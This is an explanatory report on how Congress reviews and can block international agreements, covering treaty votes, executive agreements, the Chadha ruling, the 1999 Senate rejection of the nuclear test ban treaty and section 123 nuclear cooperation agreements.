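# How Congress can block agreements to share sensitive technology: treaties, nuclear cooperation, the Iran review law and a possible frontier AI deal

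## What needs Congress's approval, and what can a president agree to alone?

The US president negotiates with foreign governments, but Congress can stop, delay or reshape some of the resulting agreements. This power has been important for agreements that share sensitive technology with another state or make a concession to a rival. A formal treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. Agreements to export nuclear reactors and fuel go through congressional review under section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, and nuclear agreements with Iran go through a separate review under the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015 (INARA). Most agreements never get their own vote in Congress. The same body of law would govern any future deal with a rival to jointly develop the most capable artificial intelligence systems.

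### Four kinds of agreement

In international law, a treaty is any binding agreement between states. American lawyers use the word more narrowly, for an agreement made under the Treaty Clause in Article II of the Constitution, such as the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949, which founded NATO. The president or his envoys negotiate and sign the text, two-thirds of the senators present must consent, and the president then ratifies it. Senators seldom take part in the talks. George Washington consulted the Senate in person in August 1789 about treaties with the Southern Indians, and observers reported that he was so frustrated he vowed never to do it again (Mulligan, 2023, *International Law and Agreements*). Senators can, however, attach conditions to their consent, and the president cannot ratify the treaty without accepting them.

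A congressional-executive agreement is also binding, but Congress authorises it by ordinary statute, with a majority in each chamber and the president's signature. Congress can do this after the negotiators have finished, as it did for the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), or in advance, as it did in 2018 for agreements on sharing electronic data with foreign governments. A sole executive agreement rests on nothing but the president's own constitutional powers. Richard Nixon's administration ended American participation in the Vietnam War with one, the peace agreement of 1973. (Presidents also make some executive agreements under the authority of an earlier treaty, for instance on the running of a military base abroad.)

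Governments can also make promises to one another without creating any duty under international law. The Helsinki Accords of 1975, in which 35 states made commitments on borders, human rights and scientific cooperation, were non-binding, as was the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers. A president can make such a commitment quickly, but later presidents have shown that they can drop it quickly too.

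Mulligan cites estimates that more than 90% of US international agreements are executive agreements, not treaties that need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Dividing the executive agreements into those with Congress's backing and those without is harder, because the State Department often cites a statute and Article II together without explaining whether either would be enough alone. In the reports it has published since October 2023, the department relied on statutes most often and on earlier treaties least, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026). It justified several agreements by Article II alone, including a security agreement with Ukraine. Hollis (2026), in *GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice*, counted 88 non-binding commitments among the 311 agreements and instruments that the department reported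 to Congress between October 2023 and March 2025, or 28%. That is probably an undercount, because the reporting law leaves out instruments that rest on military or intelligence authorities.

### Why the form is partly a choice

No court has ruled on which subjects require a treaty and which a president may settle by executive agreement. When opponents of NAFTA argued that it should have gone to the Senate as a treaty, a federal appeals court declined to decide because it considered the form of an agreement a political question. Mulligan summarises legal scholars' competing theories. Bruce Ackerman and David Golove argued in 1995 that practice since the Second World War had made the congressional-executive agreement a complete alternative to the treaty. Laurence Tribe answered that the Treaty Clause is the only way to approve significant agreements. John Yoo took a middle position in 2001,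 arguing that a statute is enough where the subject lies within Congress's listed powers, such as foreign commerce, but that arms control and alliances need a treaty. A deal to share technology with military uses is hard to classify under Yoo's theory because it is both a trade agreement and a security agreement.

In practice the State Department decides, using a list of eight factors. They include how far the agreement commits or endangers the whole nation, whether it needs new legislation, how long it will last, what the United States has done in similar cases and what Congress prefers. The list does not weight the factors, which leaves the department room to choose. On 26 May 1972, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union concluded both a treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles, which needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and a five-year interim agreement on offensive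 missiles, which Congress approved by ordinary statute.

The Senate has tried to narrow this freedom for arms control. When it consented to the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it declared that it would consider agreements limiting American forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner" only as treaties. This is stricter than a 1961 arms control law, as amended, which generally bars such limits unless they come through a treaty or further legislation.

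The president's freedom also depends on where Congress stands on the subject of the deal. The usual account of this comes from Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion in the Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the 1952 case in which the Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War. Jackson argued that presidential power rises and falls with Congress's position:

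- With Congress's express or implied authorisation, the president's authority is at its maximum.
- Where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, he acts in a "zone of twilight", in which Jackson expected events to settle the matter more than legal theory.
- Against the expressed or implied will of Congress, his power is "at its lowest ebb". He then has only "his own constitutional powers minus any constitutional powers of Congress over the matter".

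A congressional-executive agreement has the strongest legal basis because Congress has authorised it. Congress has usually neither approved nor opposed a sole executive agreement, and its attitude can decide whether the agreement stands. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld an agreement with Iran over frozen assets and legal claims largely because Congress had long accepted presidents settling claims this way. A president who acts against Congress's will wins only if the power belongs exclusively to him, as in *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), where the Court struck down a statute that intruded on the president's exclusive power to recognise foreign states. If Congress opposes an agreement and the president's own authority is doubtful, Mulligan thinks it unclear whether courts would give the agreement effect. The president's authority to share technology is more doubtful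 than his authority to recognise states, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce.

Presidents can avoid much of this argument by making the commitment non-binding, which the executive branch claims it can do without authorisation from Congress. But a non-binding commitment does not change domestic law. A president can promise to grant export licences that a statute already allows him to grant. If a statute forbids the export, he cannot lawfully keep such a promise until Congress changes the statute, and a sole executive agreement probably would not override the statute either.

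### Approval, disapproval and the Chadha decision

Congress can require its approval before an agreement takes effect, or it can let the agreement take effect unless Congress objects in time. Under an approval rule, the president must assemble a majority, so Congress can block the agreement by not acting. Under a disapproval rule, the agreement takes effect unless his opponents assemble a majority, usually within a fixed period. The Treaty Clause is an approval rule with an unusually high voting threshold. The Iran review law (INARA) and most reviews of nuclear cooperation agreements are disapproval rules.

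Congress used to be able to block executive actions much more easily. From 1932 it wrote provisions known as legislative vetoes into its statutes. The first came from a bargain in which Herbert Hoover, who wanted authority to reorganise the government, offered to let either chamber cancel his plans by its own vote. By the early 1980s there were hundreds of these provisions. Some let one chamber block an executive action by simple resolution. Others required a concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass but which never goes to the president, so he cannot veto it.

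The Supreme Court ruled the legislative veto unconstitutional in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026) covers the history. Jagdish Rai Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and an immigration judge suspended his deportation because it would cause him hardship. The House of Representatives then used a legislative veto to cancel the suspension. Chief Justice Warren Burger reasoned that the House had legislated by changing the legal rights of a person outside Congress, and that the Constitution requires legislation to pass both chambers and be presented to the president. Two weeks later the Court affirmed a ruling that struck down a two-chamber veto as well.

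Justice Byron White, in dissent, thought the decision left Congress a bad choice between writing impossibly detailed laws and surrendering its lawmaking to the executive. Justice William Rehnquist made a narrower objection that bears more directly on review laws. He argued that Congress had delegated the power and kept the veto as parts of one bargain, so a court that strikes down the veto should strike down the power too. But the Court struck down only the veto, both then and in a later case about airline regulation, and lower courts have generally done the same. Presidents therefore kept powers that Congress had granted on the condition that it could easily veto their use.

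Congress responded by amending several statutes to use joint resolutions instead of simple or concurrent ones, according to the House's guide to its own procedure. A joint resolution has the force of law, but only if the president signs it or two-thirds of each chamber override his veto. A president who has just concluded an agreement will naturally veto a resolution that disapproves it. So in practice, *Chadha* raised the vote needed to block a deal from a majority in one or both chambers to two-thirds of both.

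In *Chadha*, the Court approved of laws that make the executive report a proposed action and then wait while Congress considers it. Some statutes lengthen the wait if Congress passes a resolution of disapproval, so that the action stays on hold while the president considers a veto and Congress considers an override. The Supreme Court has never ruled on these longer waits. The Congressional Research Service regards their constitutionality as an open question, because Congress would be extending a legal restraint on the executive without passing a law, though only to give the lawmaking process time to finish.

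### The Iran war resolution of June 2026

Some of the old provisions remain in law. Section 5(c) of the War Powers Resolution of 1973 still directs the president to withdraw forces from unauthorised hostilities if Congress so orders by concurrent resolution. After *Chadha*, some members wanted to require a joint resolution instead. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Vetoes After Chadha*, Congress left the text unchanged and created a separate procedure for joint resolutions.

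Both chambers used the old text for the first time in June 2026, against the war that the United States had been fighting in Iran since 28 February. The House voted 215 to 208 for a concurrent resolution directing the president to remove American forces from the hostilities. The Senate adopted it on 23 June by 50 votes to 48, with four Republicans in favour, according to Roll Call's *Senate joins House in calling for stop to US war on Iran* (2026). A White House official told reporters that the resolution had no force of law and had passed only because two Republicans were absent (Al-Monitor, 2026). Its sponsor, Representative Gregory Meeks, said that it bound the president and that he would explore legal avenues (News From The States). The administration continued the war. In November the Senate voted 51 to 48 against a further war powers resolution, which the House had passed in September.

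The White House has the stronger argument on the narrow legal question. Anderson (2026), in *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran*, notes that no court has ruled on section 5(c) and that some scholars think *Chadha* may not reach it, but he reports the prevailing view that it is probably unconstitutional. He also argues that such a resolution has legal effects even if it is not law. Presidents defend their wars partly by pointing to Congress's acquiescence, which is harder to claim after both chambers have voted against a war. Some judges have also suggested that they would be more willing to hear a dispute between the branches once Congress has formally opposed the president. The same reasoning should apply to international agreements. A concurrent resolution against a technology deal would not cancel it, but it would be evidence that the president was acting at Jackson's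 lowest ebb, which could matter if somebody with standing challenged the deal in court.

### The votes

A treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators present. If all 100 senators vote, 67 must vote in favor, so 34 can defeat the treaty. Absences can lower both numbers slightly. The nuclear test ban treaty fell well short of two-thirds in 1999.

A congressional-executive agreement, which Congress approves by ordinary statute, faces a lower bar than a treaty but usually needs more than a simple majority in the Senate. Senators can prolong debate on most measures indefinitely unless 60 of them vote to end it, a step called cloture. Forty-one senators can therefore block such an agreement unless Congress has set up a faster procedure for it.

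When a deal takes effect unless Congress disapproves it, opponents need a majority in both chambers to block it, plus 60 senators for cloture if no faster procedure applies. If the president vetoes the disapproval, they need 67 senators and 290 representatives to override the veto, so 34 senators or 146 representatives can save the deal. If 41 senators refuse to support cloture, the president doesn't need to use the veto.

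| Route | Votes that carry the deal | Votes that stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | 67 senators | 34 senators |
| Congressional-executive agreement, ordinary procedure | 60 senators for cloture, then a majority in each chamber | 41 senators, or 218 representatives |
| Agreement open to a resolution of disapproval | 34 senators or 146 representatives to sustain a veto | 67 senators and 290 representatives |
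| Sole executive agreement or non-binding commitment, no review law | None | 67 senators and 290 representatives, to pass a law against it over a veto |

If 60 senators and 250 representatives oppose a deal with a rival, it fails as a treaty, with only 40 senators in favour. Under a disapproval law, both chambers pass a resolution against the deal and the president vetoes it. The deal then goes ahead because its opponents are seven senators and 40 representatives short of the votes to override him. If the Iran measure voted on in June 2026 had been a joint resolution, overriding a veto with the same attendance would have taken 66 senators and 282 representatives, 16 and 67 more than voted for it.

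Faster procedures let a measure avoid a cloture vote in the Senate, but the president can still veto it. Anderson explains that under the War Powers Resolution, a senator can force a joint resolution to the floor, where the Senate can pass it by simple majority, while the House has a fast track only for concurrent resolutions. That is why the two chambers voted on different kinds of measure in the spring of 2026. Opponents who lack the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto sometimes succeed through other legislation. During Trump's first term, majorities in both chambers opposed American involvement in the war in Yemen but could not override his veto. Congress instead wrote limits into the annual defence bill, which he accepted because he needed the rest of it.

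### What presidents must report

Congress can object only to agreements it knows about. In 1969 a Senate subcommittee began to uncover military aid and base agreements that the executive had made without telling Congress. In 1972 Congress passed the Case-Zablocki Act, which required the secretary of state to send Congress the text of every binding agreement other than a treaty within 60 days of its entry into force. The act did not cover non-binding commitments, and Hollis describes the JCPOA as probably the most prominent example of an administration using one to get around the act.

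Congress closed part of the gap with a law passed in December 2022 that took effect in September 2023. The State Department must now report every month on the agreements the executive has signed and those that have entered into force, explain the legal authority for each, and publish most of them within 120 days. The duty also covers "qualifying non-binding instruments" for the first time. An instrument qualifies if one could reasonably expect it to have a significant impact on American foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of either foreign affairs committee asks for it in writing. The senior Democrat on the Senate committee made such a request in April 2025 to obtain the government's arrangements with El Salvador for detaining people removed from the United States.

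The exemption for instruments made under the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies is wide. It could matter a great deal for sensitive technology, because a non-binding arrangement on military AI might fall under it. Such arrangements do not always fall under it in practice, since the State Department has reported a multilateral political understanding on the responsible military use of AI.

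Compliance has been patchy. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, found in *International Commitments* (2026) that the department reported 90 of the 311 agreements and instruments late, by an average of 2.3 monthly cycles. Congress learned of one agreement about five months after it was concluded. GAO also found that the department used one blanket statement about the president's Article II powers as the legal authority for its non-binding instruments. Congress has sometimes withheld money for agreements reported late, as it did in 1988–89 and 2005–07. The courts may add some pressure. On 31 August 2026 a federal judge allowed the publisher of *Lawfare*, a national security law website, to proceed with most of its lawsuit against the department over late and missing publication.

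Reporting an agreement does not by itself give Congress a vote or delay the agreement, so it can matter which law the president reports it under. In June 2026 the administration sent Congress the Islamabad memorandum, a preliminary agreement with Iran signed on 17 June. Hollis complained in July that the administration had not made clear whether it was reporting under the Case-Zablocki Act or under INARA, which would have started a review period. By September the Congressional Research Service was listing the memorandum among the non-binding instruments reported under the Case-Zablocki Act.

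## Why did the Senate reject the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999?

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) would ban all nuclear explosions, however small, whereas earlier treaties only limit nuclear tests. The United States had observed a testing moratorium since 1992, which ratification would have made permanent. Most Americans and the country's senior military leaders favoured the treaty, but the Senate rejected it on 13 October 1999 by 51 votes to 48. According to *Senate Rejection of Treaty Leaves Much Unresolved* (Dannheisser, 1999), this was the first time in the nuclear age that the Senate had turned down an arms control agreement.

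### Two years in committee, two weeks to a vote

Bill Clinton signed the treaty on 24 September 1996 and sent it to the Senate a year later. It went to the Foreign Relations Committee, whose Republican chairman, Jesse Helms, opposed it. In January 1998 Helms told Clinton that he would hold no hearings until the administration submitted two other agreements he disliked, the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and a set of changes to the 1972 treaty on missile defences. A committee chairman can keep a treaty from reaching the two-thirds vote in the Senate for as long as his party lets him.

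Democrats tried to force the treaty out of committee in the summer of 1999. On 20 July all 45 Democratic senators asked for hearings, and in September Byron Dorgan of North Dakota threatened to obstruct the Senate's routine business until he got a vote. They did not know that Jon Kyl, an Arizona Republican, had been canvassing his colleagues since the spring. Kyl later said that by 14 September he had persuaded 34 senators to vote no, enough to defeat the treaty. Daryl Kimball, who directed a coalition of groups campaigning for the treaty, recounts this in the Arms Control Association's *What Went Wrong*.

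On 30 September the Republican majority leader, Trent Lott, suddenly offered a vote within a week, after ten hours of debate. The Democrats objected, bargained for more time, and on 1 October accepted 14 hours of debate, one amendment for each side and a vote as early as 12 October. White House staff thought this was far too little time to win over doubters and had advised against the deal. But the Democrats had demanded a vote for two years and would have looked foolish refusing one. They also thought leaving the treaty in committee would do about as much harm as losing the vote, and that after 1999 the election campaign would delay a vote until at least the middle of 2001.

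The deal was a unanimous consent agreement, which sets the terms of a debate if no senator objects. Changing those terms also requires every senator's consent, so the Democrats could not get out of the deal when they realized they would lose the vote. On 8 October Clinton asked for a postponement "because we don't have the votes", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Seeks Delay in Vote on Test-Ban Treaty Ahead of Sure Defeat* (1999), and suggested he could wait until after the 2000 election. The treaty's opponents wanted a written promise that he would not bring it back during his presidency, but he refused because he thought other countries would take it to mean that the United States had given up on non-proliferation for an election year.

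On 12 October, 62 senators, 24 Republicans and 38 Democrats, asked their leaders to put the vote off until the next Congress (*Letter signed by 62 Senators requesting a delay*, Congressional Record, 1999). Republicans John Warner and Richard Lugar would have voted against the treaty that day, and Democrats Daniel Patrick Moynihan and Joseph Biden would have voted for it, but all four wanted a delay. The Democratic leader, Tom Daschle, promised not to press for a vote before the next Congress unless extraordinary circumstances arose. Lott seemed close to accepting. Then Kyl, Helms and three other Republicans told him they would block any new agreement, which a single senator could do by objecting.

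The Senate had set the treaty aside for a spending bill, and Lott needed a majority to return to it on 13 October. Five of the 24 Republicans who had asked for a delay could still have stopped him by voting with the Democrats, but none did, and the motion passed 55 to 45 on party lines. That evening, Republicans John Chafee, James Jeffords, Gordon Smith and Arlen Specter voted for the treaty. Every Democrat joined them except Robert Byrd, who answered "present" after complaining about the procedure, as the Congressional Record's *Closing Remarks of Debate and Roll Call Vote* (1999) shows. The treaty fell 19 votes short of the two-thirds it needed.

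### Could inspectors catch a cheat?

Opponents argued that nobody could verify a ban on all explosions. C. Paul Robinson, director of Sandia National Laboratories, one of the three US nuclear weapons laboratories, gave the most careful version of this argument to the Senate Armed Services Committee on 7 October. His opinion carried weight because he had negotiated the inspection rules that allowed the Senate to approve two earlier testing treaties unanimously in 1990.

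The CTBT would set up a worldwide network of stations to detect the shock waves, sound and radioactive material from a nuclear test. *Statement of C. Paul Robinson* (Robinson, 1999) explained that the network's designers had informally aimed to detect explosions of about one kiloton, equal to a thousand tons of TNT, if the testing country made no effort to hide them. American intelligence could detect smaller ones in some places, but some nuclear experiments release so little energy that Robinson thought monitors would probably never identify them with confidence. The treaty would allow on-site inspections only if 30 of the 51 members of its executive council agreed, and he did not believe that any country would let inspectors catch it "red-handed". He argued that if the United States set off no nuclear explosions of any size while others tested below the threshold of detection, it would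 be at "an intolerable disadvantage".

Kimball replied that tests too small to detect would be of little use to a country that cheated, because it could not properly assess a modern two-stage thermonuclear weapon with a test below a few hundred tons. A ban would therefore work if it deterred larger tests. A government planning one would have to weigh the risk of exposure against the benefit. Supporters also pointed out that the monitoring network would give the United States data from places where it had no access, while other countries paid three-quarters of the cost.

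Robinson thought that small tests could be useful for some designs, and Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, doubted that anyone could know they would stay unimportant "in an age of rapidly exploding technology". Both sides agreed that the monitoring system could miss tests below a certain size, but they disagreed about how much a rival could learn from those tests and how much risk was acceptable.

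### Could the arsenal stay reliable without tests?

The materials and parts in nuclear warheads deteriorate with age. Since 1992 the Energy Department had kept warheads reliable without nuclear explosions by taking them apart for inspection, remaking components, running laboratory experiments and simulating detonations on supercomputers. It called this programme stockpile stewardship. The Senate had to decide whether to rely on this programme permanently.

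Opponents said that past experience counted against the programme. Lott and others cited a 1987 laboratory report which found that a third of the weapon designs introduced since 1958 had needed nuclear tests after deployment to resolve problems. Six former defence secretaries, among them James Schlesinger, Dick Cheney and Donald Rumsfeld, wrote to Lott opposing the treaty, and Kyl quoted them when he opened his case in the Congressional Record. Kimball answered with a later study by all three weapons laboratories. Of some 830 defects found in stockpiled weapons between 1958 and 1993, nuclear tests had revealed fewer than 1%, and inspectors had found the rest by examining warheads. This is good evidence that testing is a poor way to look for faults, but weaker evidence that engineers could be sure of their repairs without testing them.

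In *Nuclear Testing* (Drell, Cornwall and colleagues, 1995), the JASON group, scientists who advise the government on defence, judged the weapons intended for the long-term stockpile to be safe and reliable, and thought the United States could maintain them under a permanent test ban. The report informed Clinton's decision that year to seek a zero-yield ban.

The three laboratory directors had supported that decision, but they were more cautious in October 1999. Robinson told the senators that confidence in the weapons would eventually decline without testing, though no one could predict how quickly. Bruce Tarter, the director of Lawrence Livermore, gave stewardship "an excellent chance" but said it was "not a sure thing". Tarter (1999), *Stockpile Stewardship and a Comprehensive Test Ban*, describes a race to build the new tools within about a decade, before the scientists who had worked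 on real tests retired. Every year, Congress had given the programme less money than requested. Opponents quoted these doubts in the debate the next day.

That same day the directors issued a clarification, *Joint Statement by Three Nuclear Weapons Laboratory Directors* (Robinson, Browne and Tarter, 1999). They confirmed that the weapons were safe and reliable and said they were confident that a fully supported programme could keep them so, though they had never guaranteed this. In 1995 they had backed a zero-yield ban only after the White House agreed to six safeguards, including steady funding, readiness to resume testing, and a promise that the president would consider leaving the treaty if he could no longer certify a critical weapon. Robinson called this last promise the most important concession by far.

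The debate was therefore partly about whether later governments would keep these promises. Robinson recalled that the United States had made similar promises about staying ready to test when it joined the limited test ban of 1963, and had then cut the budget for them by about half each year. He urged the Senate to write the six safeguards into its consent and review them regularly. Kissinger argued that a president would find it hard to leave a permanent treaty with many members, whatever the text allowed. The National Academies reviewed the technical questions in 2002 and 2012 and concluded both times that the United States could maintain its existing weapons without testing if the programme had adequate resources. This supports the directors' conditional answer.

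### The merits, the parties and the White House

After the vote, Lott said that the Senate had judged the treaty on its substance, and Clinton blamed politics. The roll calls partly support both of them. Some Republicans who often supported international agreements voted against the treaty and gave technical reasons. By the end of the first day of debate, Lugar, Warner, Pete Domenici and Chuck Hagel had all announced that they would vote no. Domenici's state, New Mexico, had two of the three laboratories. According to the International Information Programs' *Congressional Report* (1999), many Republicans who voted no still wanted the moratorium to continue and thought that the Senate could approve a test ban later. They objected to a permanent and absolute ban.

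The treaty's terms made these objections harder to answer. The United States had at first wanted an easier way to withdraw after ten years and permission for very small tests, but it gave up both during the negotiations when other governments resisted. Helms told the Senate that the administration wanted its consent but had never sought its advice. The criticism has some force, although Republican leaders had shown little interest in helping to negotiate any test ban. Other governments might not have signed a treaty that the Senate would have approved more easily.

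The timing of the vote is harder to explain by the treaty's merits. A majority of senators had asked in writing for a delay, but the Senate refused it on a party-line vote. In a speech the day before, Bob Smith, a New Hampshire Republican, said that postponement would let the White House claim that it had saved the treaty and go on blaming Republicans, and that there was "no conservative victory in that". Relations between the parties were already bad after the House impeached Clinton in December 1998 and the Senate acquitted him in February 1999. Lott also had to consider conservatives who had not forgiven him for voting for the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997.

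Democrats complained that Republicans had rushed the treaty through. According to a comparison Daschle put in the Congressional Record (1999), the Foreign Relations Committee had held 23 days of hearings on the treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles and 14 on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but scheduled only one on the test ban. Helms replied that three committees had held seven hearings on the treaty and that the Senate had scheduled 22 hours of floor debate, more than for any other recent arms control treaty, though Lott expected it to use 15 or 16. Helms was probably right that the floor debate was not unusually short. But senators usually settle their doubts before that stage, while a committee takes evidence and the administration bargains over conditions, and in 1999 they had almost no time for this. Lugar, who voted against the treaty, complained that a process of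 many months had shrunk to a few days and that many senators knew little about the subject.

The administration had also wasted much of the previous two years. Kimball blames it for never appointing a senior official to run the campaign, for putting NATO expansion first, and for hoping that the Russian parliament would approve another arms treaty, which would have let Clinton send Helms the missile defence agreements he was demanding. The president began lobbying senators in earnest only after Lott had scheduled the vote, when most opponents had already committed themselves. Kimball's criticism of the White House is worth taking seriously because he advocated for the treaty and is harsher on its opponents than on its supporters.

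Better handling might still not have saved the treaty. Of the 24 Republicans who asked for a delay, 20 voted no. Supporters needed 19 more votes, so they would have had to win over nearly all of those 20 or find others among Republicans who did not want a delay. More time and negotiated conditions might have won a majority and left the treaty pending, but supporters were far short of two-thirds. Party politics explains the timing of the October 1999 vote better than it explains the treaty's lack of support.

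### What other presidents gave to win two-thirds

Ronald Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev in December 1987. It required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy a whole class of missiles, and the Senate approved it in May 1988 by 93 votes to 5. Democrats, the party more inclined to support arms control, held the majority and could schedule the vote, and few Republicans wanted to vote against a popular conservative president. Reagan still made concessions. Senators held up the debate until the Soviets confirmed in writing how inspections would work. They also attached a condition that future presidents could not reinterpret the treaty without the Senate's agreement, because Reagan had recently tried to reinterpret the 1972 treaty on missile defences. Reagan objected to the condition but ratified the treaty with it.

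The Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest comparison with the test ban, because Clinton was president, Helms chaired the Foreign Relations Committee and Republicans held 55 seats for both votes. The Senate approved the convention in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, with 29 Republicans in favour, compared with four for the test ban two and a half years later. To win Republican votes, Clinton had accepted 28 conditions on the Senate's consent and agreed to merge two foreign policy agencies into the State Department, which Helms had long wanted. On the day of the vote, Clinton also promised Lott in a letter that he would withdraw from the convention if other countries used it to spread chemical weapons, and Lott then voted in favour.

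Impeachment came between the two votes and may account for some of the lost Republican support. But the American military also had much less to lose from the chemical treaty. The United States was already destroying its chemical weapons under a 1985 law, while it still relied on nuclear weapons to deter attack. By October 1999 Clinton also had little left to offer. He had made his main concessions, the six safeguards, to the laboratories four years earlier, and the agreement with Lott allowed each side only one amendment.

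Barack Obama brought the New START treaty, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, to the Senate in 2010. Kyl, who had organised the opposition in 1999, now led the bargaining for the Republicans and wanted more money for the same weapons laboratories. The administration raised its planned spending on them and on the weapons factories to about $85 billion over ten years. The Foreign Service Journal (2010) reported that some conservatives also worried about the treaty's preamble, which linked offensive weapons with missile defences. Obama responded with a letter promising to go ahead with missile defences in Europe. The Senate approved the treaty on 22 December by 71 votes to 26, with support from thirteen Republicans but not Kyl.

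| Treaty | Votes for and against | Votes needed | What the president gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty, 1988 | 93–5 | 66 | A limit on later reinterpretation, and written Soviet assurances on inspections |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | 74–26 | 67 | 28 conditions, a merger of agencies and a promise about withdrawal |
| Test ban treaty, 1999 | 48–51 | 67 | Six safeguards, settled with the laboratories in 1995 |
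| New START, 2010 | 71–26 | 65 | About $85 billion for the weapons complex and a pledge on missile defences |

The last two successful treaties passed with only seven and six votes to spare, even after the presidents made large concessions. Negotiators also risk making a concession to a senator who still votes no, as Kyl did in 2010. Obama's spending promise was probably worth making anyway, because other Republicans cared about it.

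### Keeping to a treaty without ratifying it

A president who cannot get two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty may still keep to it. Jimmy Carter signed SALT II, a limit on long-range nuclear weapons, with the Soviet Union in June 1979. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December, he asked the Senate to put off its vote, and it never held one. Carter continued to observe the treaty's purpose as a matter of international law. Reagan had campaigned against the treaty, but he kept to its limits as a matter of policy until 1986. By then it would have expired even if the Senate had approved it.

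Under international law, a government that has signed a treaty should not defeat the treaty's "object and purpose" until it makes clear that it will not join. Helms wanted a formal defeat in 1999 partly because he feared that the test ban would otherwise bind the United States without the Senate's consent. Daschle replied that only the president could end the obligation. Five days after the vote, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright told foreign governments that the United States would continue to act as a signatory. Lott and Helms protested, but Kimball argued that they were wrong, citing SALT II as a case in which presidents, not the Senate, had decided when to stop observing an unratified treaty.

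Later presidents differed on the treaty, but none resumed testing. George W. Bush's administration opposed ratification and kept the moratorium, as Nagan and Slemmens record. Obama promised in 2009 to pursue ratification but never brought the treaty to a vote, and it remains with the Foreign Relations Committee. It cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it. By August 2016, 36 had done so, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Update on Comprehensive Test Ban, & More from CRS* (2016). The United States and China were among the eight that had not. The Stimson Center described the outcome as "half a loaf" for each side in the original dispute, because the treaty was not in force but the major nuclear powers were not testing.

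Russia ratified the treaty in 2000. In November 2023 Vladimir Putin signed a law withdrawing the ratification, on the grounds that Russia should be in the same position as the United States, which had signed the treaty but not ratified it. Russian officials said they would not test unless the Americans did so first. The United States had no strong answer to the withdrawal, because it had itself left the treaty unratified for the 24 years since the Senate vote.

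In October 2025 Donald Trump announced that he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. A few days later his energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Two former defence officials, Eric Edelman and Franklin Miller, were among the critics. An article in the National Institute for Public Policy's *Proceedings December 2025* (2026) answered such criticism by citing official American claims that Russia and China had been testing in secret for years. Congress had banned American tests from late 1996 unless another country tested, but India's explosions in 1998 lifted that ban. A president who wanted to resume testing would therefore face few legal obstacles apart from America's signature of the test ban treaty, which he could disown.

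In February 2026 the State Department accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test in June 2020. The organisation that runs the treaty's monitoring network said it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test then. Neither statement settles whether China tested, because a small enough explosion would fall below the threshold Robinson described to the Senate in 1999.

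## How does Congress review agreements to share nuclear technology?

An agreement to sell nuclear reactors abroad usually needs no Senate votes, whereas the test ban treaty needed 67. Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 forbids the export of reactors, their critical parts and reactor fuel to any country that has no cooperation agreement with the United States. Congress wrote the conditions for these "123 agreements" into the act, and it has a limited time to object to each new one. The United States has 26 of them, covering 50 countries, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Two Senate Democrats push last-ditch effort to block Saudi nuclear deal* (2026). It has agreements with its main rivals, China and Russia.

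### Nine conditions and an assessment

The secretary of state negotiates a 123 agreement with the technical help and consent of the secretary of energy. The two secretaries send it to the president together with the views of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the agency that licenses nuclear exports. The text must include nine conditions. Congress tightened these in 1978, four years after India tested its first nuclear device. As set out in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, they come to this:

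1. The partner keeps safeguards, meaning checks against diversion to weapons, on everything transferred for as long as it holds it, even if the agreement ends.
2. A partner without recognised nuclear weapons lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, apply safeguards to all its peaceful nuclear activities, including those that use nothing American.
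3. The partner uses nothing from the United States for nuclear explosives or any other military purpose.
4. The United States can demand its material and equipment back if the partner sets off a nuclear device or ends its IAEA safeguards.
5. The partner passes nothing on to others without American consent.
6. It protects nuclear material with adequate physical security.
7. It does not enrich or reprocess the material without American approval.
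8. It stores plutonium and highly enriched uranium only where the United States has agreed.
9. It accepts the same conditions for anything it builds with sensitive nuclear technology from the United States.

Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and reprocessing separates plutonium from used fuel. Either process can produce material for a power station or a bomb. Agreements with states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, because they tested a weapon before 1967, need not include IAEA safeguards on the whole programme or a right of return. An agreement with China or Russia must therefore meet fewer conditions than one with Saudi Arabia.

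The State Department then writes a Nuclear Proliferation Assessment Statement, with a classified annex, which examines whether the text meets each condition and whether the safeguards are adequate. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, a separate body, prepared the statement until 1998, but now the department that negotiated the agreement also assesses it. The president must also state in writing that the agreement will promote, and will not unreasonably endanger, "the common defense and security".

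### Why 90 days take longer than 90 days

The president must consult the two foreign affairs committees for at least 30 days and then submit the agreement to Congress for another 60. In practice presidents send everything at the start, and the two periods run one after the other, as Kerr and Nikitin explain in *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (2026). Both periods are counted in days of "continuous session", which include weekends and holidays but exclude days when either chamber has adjourned for more than three days under a concurrent resolution. If Congress adjourns for good at the end of its two-year term, the count goes back to zero.

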